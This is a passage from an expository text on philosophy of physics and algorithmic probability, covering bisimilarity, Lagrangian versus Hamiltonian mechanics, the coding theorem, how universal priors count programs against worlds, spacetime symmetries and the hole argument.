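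The result depends heavily on the readings. If the reading is the content of cell 1, no two of the ring's eight states are bisimilar, because each leads to a different sequence of readings. If the reading is the number of cells that are on, the states fall into four groups, and 100 is bisimilar to a frozen state with one cell on. If there are no readings, all worlds that never end are bisimilar, so the criterion cannot distinguish an unchanging world from a changing one.

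For worlds without chance, two starting states are bisimilar exactly when they produce the same sequence of readings. In worlds with chance, two states can produce the same readings with the same probabilities and still not be bisimilar. Suppose that two worlds both read 0, then 0, and then either 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one world, chance decides the outcome at the last step. In the other, chance decides it at the first step, which leads to one of two hidden states that both read 0, one followed by 1 and the other by 2. The worlds are not bisimilar, because only the first has a middle state that can lead to either 1 or 2. But an observer who sees only the readings cannot tell them apart.

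It is hard to say exactly when two theories are observationally equivalent. Weatherall points out that we would need to describe every possible observation in terms that do not presuppose either theory. It is unclear, for instance, how Newton's theory of gravity would represent the surroundings of a black hole. John Norton argues that if we could prove that two theories agree on every observation, they would have to be so similar that either they are the same theory or one is clearly preferable, for example because the other has unnecessary structure.

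### Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics

Classical mechanics is a hard test for these criteria because physicists use two versions of it and usually regard them as the same theory. The Lagrangian version describes a state by positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian version by positions and momenta. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian is

L = ½mv² − ½kx²,

where x is the position and v the velocity. The momentum is p = ∂L/∂v = mv, and the Hamiltonian, or total energy, is

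H = pv − L = p²/2m + ½kx².

Both versions imply that the mass times the acceleration is −kx.

The philosopher Jill North argues that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics differ because the Hamiltonian version has less structure. In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) also points to a difference in their geometry but considers the Lagrangian version the natural one.

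Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, replies that models of different shapes can still belong to equivalent theories. In general relativity, for example, some physicists give time a positive sign and space a negative one, and others do the reverse. The models are not isomorphic, but the difference is only a convention. Using categorical equivalence, Barrett proves three results about mechanics, which depend on what the arrows must preserve:

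| What the arrows preserve | Are the theories equivalent? |
|---|---|
| The division of a state into positions and velocities (or momenta), and the exact values of L and H | Yes |
| The same on the Lagrangian side, but only H and the geometry needed to calculate motion on the Hamiltonian side | No, by the standard translation |
| The division of a state, and the motions that L and H produce, but not their exact values | No, by the standard translation |

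In the second case, the Hamiltonian version no longer distinguishes positions from momenta, while the Lagrangian version still distinguishes positions from velocities. The two versions also differ in the third case, although adding a constant to the energy changes H without affecting any motion. If we double L, each combination of x and v still leads to the same motion, so the original and doubled models are equivalent in the Lagrangian version. But the momentum becomes 2mv and the Hamiltonian becomes p²/4m + kx². A weight with momentum p now has velocity p/2m instead of p/m, so keeping x and p the same does not preserve the motion.

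The weight's position over time is the same in both theories, whichever arrows we choose. If a world is only the history of its particles' positions, the two theories describe the same world. If a world also includes a set of possible states and a law, as a dynamical system does, then whether they describe the same world depends on how much of the state's structure is real.

Barrett's results cover only systems in which velocities and momenta correspond one to one. This excludes gauge theories, in which the future values of some variables are not uniquely determined. *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* (Bradley, 2025) extends the positive result to gauge theories by first removing the redundant variables from both versions.

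### Comparing amounts of structure

North's argument requires a way to compare amounts of structure. *How to Count Structure* (Barrett 2022) examines one proposal, which is to compare symmetries. An object has more structure than another if its symmetries are some but not all of the other's. By this test, the ring with its cells and digits has more structure than its arrows alone, since only 3 of the arrows' 36 symmetries preserve the cells and digits.

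Symmetries are evidence of structure because anything definable from an object's structure must be unchanged by all of its symmetries. It also follows that removing a term from a theory may leave the world it describes unchanged. If we drop "left" from the theory of the ring but keep "right", we can still define "left" using "right".

This method cannot compare objects made of different elements, even if they are isomorphic. Isaac Wilhelm proposed comparing only the abstract pattern of the symmetries, but Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023) find in *On automorphism criteria for comparing amounts of mathematical structure* that this gives strange results. Under his proposal, a line would have at least as much structure as a plane, and a large set would have less structure than a small one, although neither set has any structure.

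The other weakness is that an object with no symmetries left to lose can still gain structure. UC Santa Barbara's *Sharpening Occam's razor* illustrates this with two asymmetric ink blots, one clearly more irregular than the other. An example closer to a world hypothesis is an infinite row of cells, each with its own name. Only the identity rearrangement preserves the names. Filling the row with an arbitrary pattern of 0s and 1s may add an infinite amount of information, but it removes no symmetry. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no method based only on symmetries can be fully satisfactory.

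Barrett also considers comparing whole theories by what a translation between them "forgets". This avoids both weaknesses, but the result depends on the translation. For one simple pair of theories, one translation implies that they have equal structure, another that the first has more, and a third that the second has more. In *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us About Structure?*, Barrett and Manchak test a method based on the coordinate systems that best suit a space, and find that it shares a known problem with the method based on symmetries.

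### What a computer can decide

No procedure can always tell whether two programs have the same output, although a computer can always check whether they have the same text. This follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, a question about what it computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. To see why, take any program M and write a second program that runs M and prints a 0 after each of M's steps. If M halts, the second program prints a 1 and then 0s forever. Its output is the same as that of "print 0 forever" exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could always compare outputs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

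The same difficulty arises with more orderly kinds of world. In *RE*, a message to a mailing list, Brian Holtz (2005) suggested describing worlds as reversible cellular automata with infinitely many past and future states. A code for such a world consists of its rule and any one of its states, so one world has infinitely many codes. Two codes with the same rule describe the same world if the state in one occurs somewhere in the history of the other, and Holtz remarked that testing this is "not necessarily tractable".

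In the three-cell ring, it is easy to test whether two codes describe the same endless history. The codes 100 and 001 do, because 100 becomes 001 after two steps. On an infinite grid, we can run one state forwards and backwards until we reach the other, but the search may never end if they belong to different histories. For a universal rule, no procedure can decide every case, because one state can encode the start of a computation and the other its successful end.

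Two automata with different rules may also be the same world under a translation. Kari and Jalonen (2019), in *On the Conjugacy Problem of Cellular Automata*, call automata F and G conjugate if there is a continuous one-to-one translation H, covering all configurations of both, such that

H(F(c)) = G(H(c)) for every configuration c.

In other words, taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking a step. "Continuous" means that each cell of the translated configuration depends on only finitely many cells of the original. If the translation also works the same way everywhere on the grid, the automata are strongly conjugate. Conjugacy compares only the dynamics, while strong conjugacy also respects the arrangement of the cells in space.

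Kari and Jalonen prove that neither relation is decidable for one-dimensional automata or for reversible two-dimensional ones. Entropy measures how quickly the number of distinguishable histories grows, and conjugate automata must have the same entropy. But no procedure can even separate all the strongly conjugate pairs with zero entropy from all the pairs in which the first automaton has higher entropy than the second. Conjugacy is decidable, however, for one-dimensional automata in which every configuration returns after a fixed number of steps.

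That left open the case of reversible automata in one dimension. *Conjugacy of reversible cellular automata and one-head machines* (Salo, 2020) settled it with a method that turns any program into two reversible automata that are conjugate exactly when the program halts. If two such automata are strongly conjugate, a search through all possible local translations eventually finds one that works. Salo leaves open the exact difficulty of ordinary conjugacy and suggests that it could be far greater.

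### Whether a prior needs a decision procedure

A prior can be well defined even if no algorithm can decide when two descriptions describe the same world. The eight histories of the ring form four classes under rotation, and every pair of automata is either conjugate or not, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A universal prior already relies on this, since the total weight of all programs with a given output is a definite number even though no procedure can identify all of them. Running programs and adding each one's weight to the total for its output approximates these totals without comparing the programs.

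Definiteness is still a substantial requirement, because "the same structure" has no definite meaning until we specify which relations a translation must preserve, and "bisimilar" has no definite meaning until we specify the readings. If Coffey is right that sameness depends on interpretation, the mathematical objects alone do not determine the classes, so whoever constructs the prior has to choose them.

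Undecidability matters more when a reasoner tries to use a prior that counts each world once. If it treats 100 and 010 as different worlds but recognizes every other rotated copy in the ring, it lists five worlds instead of four and gives "nothing ever changes" a probability of 2/5 instead of 1/2. With strongly conjugate automata, it could start by treating all descriptions as different and merge them as it finds translations. It could do the reverse with programs that print forever, treating all outputs as the same at first and separating them as differences appear. Either way, its probabilities may keep changing without new observations, and it may never know whether they are final.

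## Counting programs and counting worlds in a universal prior

Even after a reasoner has decided which descriptions give the same world, it still has to turn their weights into one weight for that world. Suppose that a world is a printed history, so two programs give the same world exactly when they print the same symbols. A prior can then treat the programs in several ways:

- The program prior makes each program a separate hypothesis and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L.
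- The summed prior makes each output x a hypothesis. Its weight is m(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, summed over the programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p in bits.
- The shortest-program prior gives x the weight 2^-K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and ignores the longer ones.

### Two worlds and five programs

Suppose that world A has one 10-bit program, world B has four 12-bit programs, and the evidence has eliminated every other world.

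| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1/1024 | 1/4096 for each of four programs | 1/2 |
| Summed | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| Shortest-program | 1/1024 | 1/4096 | 4/5 |

The program prior and the summed prior assign the same probabilities to everything that happens in the world. The choice between them matters if a reasoner acts only on its most probable hypothesis. Under the program prior, A's program has probability 1/2 and each of B's has 1/8, so the reasoner picks A. Under the summed prior, A and B tie at 1/2 each. Hutter's original method, which selects the single shortest pair of programs, also ignores how many programs describe the same world.

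Demski and Garrabrant describe the prior in terms of programs produced by coin tosses. Twelve tosses can give 4,096 strings, of which four begin with A's program and four are B's programs. A short program gets its high weight because many longer strings begin with it.

Malcolm (2000), in *WR/Induction failure problem*, used a similar count to explain why the laws of nature should keep holding if every logically possible universe exists. Suppose our universe takes m axioms to specify, and a universe whose laws suddenly change takes m + p. Among all lists of up to n axioms, those that specify our universe have p more places for axioms about unrelated things than those that specify the changing universe, so more lists specify ours. The argument assumes that a list with unrelated axioms still describes our universe rather than a larger one.

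The shortest-program prior also has a problem with unfinished histories. Suppose the shortest program whose output begins with 01 goes on to print 010. Then 01 and 010 have the same weight. But 011 has some weight too, so the two continuations together weigh more than 01, which is impossible for probabilities. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* proves that shortest-program weights break this rule. The summed prior never does, because no program's output begins with both 010 and 011.

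### The coding theorem

A world can have infinitely many programs without gaining much prior weight from them. Suppose a programming language allows a comment after every program. The comment starts with n ones and a zero, which give its length, and continues with n bits that the machine ignores. An L-bit program with an empty comment takes L + 1 bits. There are 2^n versions with an n-bit comment, each L + 2n + 1 bits long, so their combined weight is 2^-(L+n+1). Adding these weights for every n gives 2^-L, only twice the weight of the shortest version. The factor is the same for every program, so comments do not favour any world.

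The coding theorem extends this to all the ways in which programs can share an output. For every finite output x,

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed number of bits, whatever x is. Leonid Levin proved the theorem, and Chaitin proved it independently. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) derives it from a lemma about allocating computer memory. The proof works roughly like this:

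1. The shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^-K(x). It remains to show that an output with a large total has a short program.
2. Run all programs by dovetailing and keep a running total for each output, adding a program's weight when it halts. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of two, 2^-k, reserve a piece of memory of size 2^-(k+1) for x.
3. The pieces for x add up to at most m(x), so all the pieces together add up to at most 1. They therefore fit into a memory of size 1. To place a new piece, take the smallest free block that is large enough and halve it until it has the right size. This method never leaves two free blocks of the same size. If every free block were too small, all of them together would be smaller than the new piece, and the requests would exceed 1.
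4. A piece of size 2^-(k+1) has an address of k + 1 bits, which specifies the left or right half of the memory, then the left or right half of that half, and so on. Since the pieces do not overlap, no address is the beginning of another, and the addresses can serve as programs. A new machine reads an address, repeats the whole process until it reserves that piece, and prints the output for which it reserved it.
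5. The universal machine can imitate the new machine if we add a fixed prefix of c bits. Therefore K(x) is at most −log2 m(x) + 2 + c.

A world with a vast number of long programs must also have a short one. For example, if a world has 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits each, its total weight is at least 2^-100, so it must also have a program of at most 102 + c bits.

Counting all of a world's programs instead of only the shortest can therefore raise its weight by at most a factor of 2^(c+2). This factor is the same for all worlds but depends on the machine, and it can be large. If c were 100, it would be about 5 × 10^30. The theorem is consistent with B's fourfold gain, but it does not determine whether A and B should tie.

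The theorem applies only to programs that halt, so it does not cover a program that prints the last moment of a finite world and then runs forever without printing anything else.

### Histories without an end

The proof relies on a machine's output being final once it halts. A history that never ends is never final, and what we can prove depends on which part of it we consider.

Let x be the beginning of an output that may continue, and let M(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints something starting with x when it reads coin tosses. The machine is monotone, so it can't erase what it has printed. As *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains, M(x) is a sum over programs, each of which ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x, so that the program's continuations aren't counted as well. The monotone complexity Km(x)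 is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x.

Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log2 M(x) differ by at most a constant. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983), using a game between two players, User and Server. User keeps asking for more memory for various items, and Server must allocate it without moving anything. Server must also keep a large enough part of each item's memory in one piece, because only a large piece has a short address. User can make a series of requests that Server cannot meet under these rules.

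The gap still has an upper limit. Schmidhuber states in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that, apart from a constant, Km(x) exceeds −log2 M(x) by at most the number of bits needed to specify −log2 M(x). If −log2 M(x) is 1,000, specifying it takes about 17 bits. Multiplicity could then raise the weight of x by a factor of about 100,000 times a constant, which is a small change on a logarithmic scale because the weight itself is about 10^-301. Gács showed that this kind of limit is the best possible in general. For strings of 0s and 1s, Day (2009) later proved in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* that the gap grows faster than Gács had shown.

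The upper limit on Km(x) for the beginnings of a history also holds for the complete, unending history. Take the three-cell ring that starts from 100 and turns forever. As the beginning x of its printout gets longer, M(x) falls but never drops below the weight of a program that prints the whole history. So −log2 M(x) levels off, and the upper limit on Km(x) levels off with it. Only finitely many programs are short enough to meet this limit, so one of them must print every beginning, and hence the entire history. Schmidhuber conjectured in 2000 that the gap is at most a constant for complete outputs, as it is for finite ones. Gács's result does not refute this, because it concerns beginnings.

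An infinite random history, which no finite program can produce, has weight zero, but each of its finite beginnings has positive weight because the machine can copy its random input to the output.

We can also describe a history as an unordered set of facts. In the ring, let the number 3t + i stand for "cell i is on at step t". The history from 100 becomes the set 1, 5, 9, 10, 14, 18 and so on. A program enumerates the set if it eventually lists each number in it and no others, in any order. This removes the arbitrary output order of a printed history, but we can no longer tell from a partial list whether an absent number will appear later.

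Let R(S) be the probability that a machine with random input enumerates exactly such a set S, and let D(S) be the length of the shortest program that enumerates it. In 1977, Robert Solovay proved that D(S) is at most 3 times −log2 R(S), apart from much smaller terms. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) reduced the 3 to 2, a bound previously proved only for finite sets. The best possible constant is between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown.

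This result allows much more multiplicity than the others. If a set has a total weight of 2^-100, we know only that it has a program of roughly 200 bits or fewer. The summed weight might exceed the weight of the shortest program by a factor of anywhere from barely more than 1 to about 2^100.

| Object | How far the shortest program can exceed −log2 of the summed weight |
|---|---|
| Finite output of a program that halts | A constant |
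| Beginning of an output that may continue | More than any constant, but at most about the logarithm of that number |
| Complete unending output with a finite program | At most about the logarithm; Schmidhuber conjectured a constant |
| Set that a program lists in any order | At most about the same number again |

Shekhovtsov and colleagues also show that infinite sets are no harder than finite ones in this respect. The problem is hard because the machine never signals that its list is complete, even when the list is finite.

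### Listing every world once

The summed prior gives each world a single weight, but the number of its programs still affects that weight. To remove this influence, we could list all the worlds without repetition and give the nth world the weight 1/(n(n+1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

We can't make this list by deleting duplicates from a list of programs, because no algorithm can always tell whether two programs have the same output. Keeping only the shortest program for each world does not work either. In *On approximate decidability of minimal programs*, Teutsch and Zimand (2014) number the programs and look for the smallest number that computes a given function. No algorithm can list infinitely many of these smallest numbers without including other numbers. Even narrowing down the candidates is hard. In some programming languages, any algorithm that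 lists candidates for the smallest number equivalent to program number e must sometimes produce a list whose length is proportional to e.

In *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration* (1958), Friedberg showed how to list every partial computable function exactly once. A partial computable function maps a program's inputs to its outputs, and it may have no output for some inputs because the program runs forever on them. A history is such a function, with a position in the printout as the input and the symbol at that position as the output.

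Brodhead and Kjos-Hanssen (2014), in *Numberings and randomness*, describe a simpler method that Martin Kummer found in 1990. To list sets of numbers, we first reserve all finite sets with an odd number of members. Each entry on the list starts by copying a program for one of the other sets. If the program looks like a duplicate of an earlier one, we stop copying it. The entry is still finite, so we can add numbers to turn it into an unused reserved set. For example, {1, 5} could become {1, 5, 9}. If the program later turns out not to be a duplicate, we start copying it again in a new entry. We also give each remaining reserved set an entry. Every set ends up on the list once, although we may never know which entries are final.

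No algorithm can translate ordinary programs into positions on Friedberg's list. If one could, we could decide whether two programs compute the same function by comparing their positions. Liu remarks in *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions Without Repetition* that Friedberg's theorem has no constructive proof in a certain precise sense. Such a proof would have to supply an algorithm for this translation.

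Friedberg's list is therefore universal in that it contains every computable function, but not in the stronger sense that applies to programming languages. A description in one programming language can be translated into another by adding a fixed prefix, which lengthens it by at most a constant.

Descriptions on Friedberg's list can be longer than ordinary programs by more than any computable amount. Suppose a computable function f gave a limit, so that the function computed by ordinary program e always appeared by position f(e). Teutsch and Zimand prove that on any list with such a limit, no algorithm can produce infinitely many positions that are the earliest for their functions. But every position on Friedberg's list is the earliest for its function, because nothing appears twice, and an algorithm can produce them all by counting 1, 2, 3 and so on. So no such f exists. For example, for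 some e the function appears only after position 2^(2^e). Writing its position takes more than 2^e bits, while writing e takes about log2(e).

A learner using this list could still learn any computable history, since each has positive weight. Its total loss would be at most about 2 log2(n) bits for the history at position n. However, a history with a short program could appear extremely late in the list, so the prior would no longer reliably favour simple worlds. The order of the list is also partly arbitrary. Swapping the first and thousandth entries gives another list without repetition, but changes the weights of both worlds by a factor of about 500,000.

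Friedberg's list also includes programs that get stuck and never finish printing a history. Liu's list avoids this by including only primitive recursive functions, which we can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. This list covers every run of a cellular automaton from a finite pattern on an empty grid, because finding a cell's state at step t takes a known amount of work. Brodhead and Kjos-Hanssen give an example of a family of objects, involving random numbers, that no algorithm can list even with repetitions.

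These lists compare histories symbol by symbol, so rotated copies of the ring's history would still appear separately.

### Priors from programs and priors from mixtures

Instead of counting programs, we could put weights directly on laws and calculate

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

Here each law νᵢ gives the probability that a history starts with x, and each weight wᵢ is positive. The νᵢ include every law whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and a program must also be able to approximate the weights from below. A law's probabilities may add up to less than 1, as with joint AIXI's hypotheses.

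Using a weighted mixture of laws seems to avoid multiplicity, but Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that such mixtures produce exactly the same priors as feeding coin tosses to universal monotone machines. One direction of the proof groups a universal machine's programs by the prefix that selects which machine to imitate. This turns the sum over programs into a mixture in which each law has weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the prefix length.

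Conversely, we can start from the weights and build a machine. If a law has weight 3/8, we can give it a 2-bit prefix and a 3-bit prefix, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The law then has two prefixes only because 3/8 is not a power of two. A difference in multiplicity may therefore reflect only how a machine represents a weight.

World B could be a similar case. Suppose its four programs are the same ten bits followed by 00, 01, 10 or 11. We could change the machine so that it starts printing after the first ten bits and never reads the other two. World B would then have a single 10-bit program. Its summed weight would stay the same, but its shortest-program weight would quadruple, and World A would lose its lead.

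Listing each law only once would not remove multiplicity either, because the summed prior M is itself one of the laws in the mixture. If M has weight w, the mixture gives every x at least w times M(x), so this one entry reintroduces the multiplicity of ordinary programs. Friedberg's list avoids the problem only because each entry is a single history.

Wood and colleagues also consider a wider class, the universally dominant priors. A program can approximate such a prior from below, and for each law, the prior gives every x at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the law gives x. Every mixture is dominant, but some dominant priors are not mixtures. A prior based on programs always leaves some probability that the output stops after x, because a short extra program can stop any other program at a chosen length. But a dominant prior can make the first bit 0 or 1 with probability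 exactly 1/2 each, which leaves no chance that the output stops before the first bit.

For a world hypothesis, this means that a program-based prior must give some weight to the possibility that the printed history ends at any given point. Dominance is enough to prove that a learner's predictions converge. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the additional properties of program-based priors are useful.

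### Formulations that make the same predictions

A physical theory often has several formulations, and one may have a shorter program than another. If shorter programs are more probable, it seems to follow that Hamiltonian mechanics is more likely to be true than Lagrangian mechanics, or the reverse, depending on the programming language.

This conclusion looks absurd when the difference is purely mathematical. We can define a real number as an infinite binary expansion or as a Dedekind cut, which divides the rational numbers into a lower and an upper part. A physical theory makes the same predictions with either definition, but nobody thinks that only one definition is true of nature. One might conclude that we should assign degrees of belief only to whole classes of theories that make the same predictions.

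The summed prior treats programs that print the same history as one hypothesis. If a 1,000-bit program and a 1,003-bit program print the same history, they add 2^-1000 and 2^-1003 to its weight, and the question of which program is true does not arise. The program prior treats them as separate hypotheses, and the shorter one always remains eight times as probable because both predict the same observations. This is a good reason not to use the program prior when programs are only ways of describing a world.

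It is less convincing as a reason to merge all theories with the same predictions. Observers would see the same things in a world where species evolved and in one where a creator made everything look exactly as if they had. The complete histories differ, though, because only one contains a creator. The summed prior over histories gives them separate weights, while a prior over observations adds their weights together.

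We need a prior over complete histories to decide which world is more probable. A common reply is that the creator is an extra detail, and adding a detail can never make a claim more probable. That rule implies only that "the evidence looks like evolution and a creator arranged it" is at most as probable as "the evidence looks like evolution". It doesn't rank the two worlds, because the shorter claim is true in both.

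Short programs can be slow, which weakens another defence of the shorter formulation, that it is easier to use. For instance, the fastest known methods for multiplying very large matrices are far more complicated than the method taught in school. A reasoner can also calculate with one formulation without believing it is truer than the other.

### Constants that observations cannot remove

A difference in multiplicity between worlds usually matters only for a short time. Suppose world A gives each observed bit a probability of 1, while world B gives it a probability of 1/2. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of A, so two observations cancel a fourfold advantage for B, and a hundred cancel an advantage of 2^100.

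The advantage is permanent if the worlds predict the same observations. If A and B differ only in a region that no observer can reach, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number. The odds stay at 1 to 1 under the summed prior and at 4 to 1 under the shortest-program prior. The choice of machine and the criterion for sameness also affect the odds permanently.

The choice between these priors matters to an agent with goals in the unobserved region, but not to a reasoner that only predicts its observations, because A and B always produce the same observations. Suppose Soares's diamond-making agent can choose one of two plans that affect only that region. The first makes 100 diamonds in world A and none in world B, and the second makes none in A and 300 in B. Under the summed prior, the plans make 50 and 150 diamonds on average, so the agent should choose the second. Under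 the shortest-program prior, the averages are 80 and 60, so it should choose the first.

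## Spacetime symmetries, identical particles and the hole argument

Philosophers and physicists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether two universes can differ in a way that has no effect under the laws of nature. The main examples are a universe shifted to one side, two identical particles that swap places, and a spacetime whose points swap roles.

### Shifted and moving universes

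In 1715 and 1716 Gottfried Leibniz exchanged letters about space with Samuel Clarke, who defended Isaac Newton's views. If all the matter in the universe were three feet farther east, every distance between bodies would be the same, so Leibniz held that this would not be a different universe. Clarke was a substantivalist, someone who believes that space exists in its own right, so he had to say that the bodies would be in different places. Relationalists, such as Leibniz, hold that only bodies and the relations between them exist.

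Newton also believed that every body has an absolute velocity through space. To see how his laws treat position and velocity, take any history of particles and replace each position x(t) with

x′(t) = x(t) + a + ut,

where a is a fixed shift and u is a fixed extra velocity. The distances between particles do not change, because every particle receives the same addition, and neither do the accelerations. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation involve only masses, distances and accelerations, so the new history obeys them if the old one did. Shifts and changes of velocity (called boosts) are therefore symmetries of these laws.

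Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, calls a feature "variant" if a symmetry of the laws changes it, and describes a common way of reasoning about such features:

1. The laws L are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. The feature X is variant under L.
3. Therefore, X is not real.

If Newton's laws were complete, this inference would eliminate absolute velocity. Applied to special relativity, it eliminates absolute simultaneity.

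In the 1989 book *World Enough and Space-Time*, the philosopher John Earman proposed that the symmetries of spacetime should match those of the laws of motion. If the laws have a symmetry that spacetime lacks, spacetime has too much structure. In the opposite case it has too little. We can test three spacetimes against Newton's laws:

| Spacetime | Structure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian | Distances, durations, and places that last through time | Too much, because a boost changes which events happen at the same place |
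| Galilean | Distances at each moment, durations, and a standard of unaccelerated motion | Match |
| Leibnizian | Distances at each moment and durations | Too little, because it has no standard of rotation |

Rotation matters because water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. Newton used this to argue against relationalism.

Earman's principle eliminates absolute velocity but does not settle the dispute about the shifted universe. Galilean spacetime is the same everywhere, so a shift is a symmetry of both the spacetime and the laws. The shifted universe differs from the original only in which points the bodies occupy. Philosophers call such a difference haecceitistic, from a Latin word for "thisness". The two universes have the same pattern of properties and relations but differ in which individuals have which properties and relations.

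### Why a symmetry should count as evidence

The inference from symmetry to unreality is not logically valid, since someone could accept Newton's laws and still believe in absolute velocity. Its defenders often say that variant features are redundant, but Dasgupta finds no sense of "redundant" that works. If it means having no effects, absolute velocity doesn't qualify, because a body's absolute velocity now helps determine its absolute velocity later. If it means that we can state the laws without absolute velocity, then absolute velocity is redundant, but a theory describes what exists as well as how it behaves, and it is unclear why everything that exists should have to appear in the laws.

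*The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* (Baker 2022) offers a narrower version. Variant quantities never affect invariant ones, which are those that no symmetry changes. For example, absolute velocities never affect later distances. Baker considers including such variant quantities a serious fault in a theory.

Dasgupta argues instead that variant features are undetectable. Suppose a device displays "at rest" when given a body at rest and "moving" when given a moving body. We give it a body at rest, and it displays "at rest". Newton's laws also allow the same universe with everything moving 5 miles per hour faster to the north. In that universe the body is moving, but the parts of the screen have the same relative positions as before, so the display still reads "at rest". Newton's laws therefore rule out such a device.

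The last step is a version of Occam's razor, on which a theory without undetectable structure is preferable to an otherwise equally good theory with it. Dasgupta concludes that Newton was reasonable to believe in absolute velocity, because he did not know of Galilean spacetime and had no equally good alternative. A reasoner that weighs hypotheses has to get this preference from its prior, because the theories with and without absolute velocity agree on every observation.

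The argument also assumes that situations related by a symmetry look the same. This would be false if every transformation that preserves the laws counted as a symmetry. For example, one such transformation swaps a history containing a single particle at rest with a history containing ten moving particles, and leaves all other histories unchanged. If this counted as a symmetry, the argument would imply that the number of particles is unreal. Dasgupta therefore includes sameness of appearance in the definition of a symmetry.

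Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, object that definitions of this type make symmetries unnecessary, because if we must already know that two situations look the same, we can apply Occam's razor directly. Fletcher suggests working out together what is observable and what counts as a symmetry, and revising both in response to new experiments and arguments. Earman himself now has doubts about the general inference, and argues in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference* (2023) that not every symmetry is a sign of redundancy.

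The inference is strongest for transformations of the whole world. A passenger below deck may not notice whether a ship is sailing or at anchor, but the difference is visible relative to the shore. A world hypothesis describes everything, including the shore, so nothing outside could reveal a boost of the whole world.

### Two particles in two boxes

With identical particles, the way we count arrangements has measurable consequences. Suppose that each of two boxes has room for a single quantum state of a particle, and that all the arrangements of two particles are equally likely:

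| How we count | Arrangements | Probability that both are in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Particles with labels | 4 | 1/2 |
| Particles without labels | 3 | 2/3 |
| Particles without labels that cannot share a state | 1 | 0 |

Photons of the same polarization follow the second row, and electrons with the same spin follow the third. In 1924 the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose derived the observed spectrum of thermal radiation by counting photons without labels, whereas counting them with labels gives the wrong spectrum.

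The measured frequencies don't establish that exchanging two photons never produces a new possibility, because they depend on the weights of the arrangements as well as on their number. Labelled particles could also share a box 2/3 of the time. If we place the first particle at random and put the second in the same box with probability 2/3, the two arrangements with both particles in one box have probability 1/3 each, and the two with one particle in each box have probability 1/6 each. An experiment can show that the total probability of finding one particle in each box is 1/3, but not whether that total belongs to one possibility or two.

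Quantum mechanics gives a better reason to drop the labels. LR is the state with particle 1 in the left box and particle 2 in the right. Photons can only be in states that stay the same when we exchange the labels, which leaves LL, RR and the superposition (LR + RL)/√2. For electrons with the same spin, exchanging the labels must reverse the sign of the state, which leaves only (LR − RL)/√2. In both cases, LR by itself is not allowed. Physicists can also write the theory without labels, by specifying only how many particles are in each box, and it makes the same predictions.

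These results concern repeated experiments in a single world. They support a law in which exchanging two photons does not produce another state, but they do not determine how to weight whole worlds. The birth orders of a causal set raise a similar counting problem, and nobody can measure the right weights by growing universes repeatedly.

### The hole argument

The points of spacetime might also be exchanged without any visible effect. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a model consists of a set of points called a manifold, a metric that gives the distances and durations between them, and the matter they contain. The modern version of the hole argument, which Earman and John Norton published in 1987, goes as follows:

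1. Take any solution of Einstein's equations.
2. Choose a region of the manifold, called the hole, that lies after some moment. It can be as small as we like.
3. Choose a smooth one-to-one map d from the manifold to itself that moves some points inside the hole and none outside it.
4. Make a second model by giving each point p the metric and matter that the point d(p) had in the first.
5. The second model is also a solution, because Einstein's equations still hold after any smooth rearrangement of this kind.
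6. The two models agree about every point outside the hole, including the entire past, but disagree about which points inside have which properties.
7. If points have identities of their own, the models represent two possible worlds with the same past and different futures. The laws and the past therefore do not determine the future.

In an example with a single galaxy, numbers label the points along its history. In the first solution, one unit always lasts one second and a star flares at point 4. The hole runs from point 2 to point 8. The map d sends point 5 to point 4, so in the second solution the star flares at point 5.

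| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Point where the star flares | 4 | 5 |
| Time from point 2 to the flare | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time from the flare to point 8 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average length of a unit before the flare, inside the hole | 1 second | 2/3 of a second |
| Average length of a unit after the flare, inside the hole | 1 second | 4/3 of a second |

The map moves the metric along with the flare, so every clock in the galaxy gives the same readings in both solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999) explains that all observations are the same in both solutions, because they depend only on quantities that such maps preserve.

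Einstein invented the hole argument in 1913, when he could not find satisfactory equations that hold in all coordinate systems, and used it to argue that no such equations were acceptable. He returned to equations of this kind in 1915 and then argued that the physical content of a theory consists only of coincidences, such as two particles meeting, and that both solutions have the same coincidences.

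Earman and Norton directed the argument against substantivalism. They wrote that determinism might turn out to be false, but "if it fails it should fail for a reason of physics". In the hole argument, it fails only because of a belief about spacetime points that makes no difference to any observation.

### Replies about what exists

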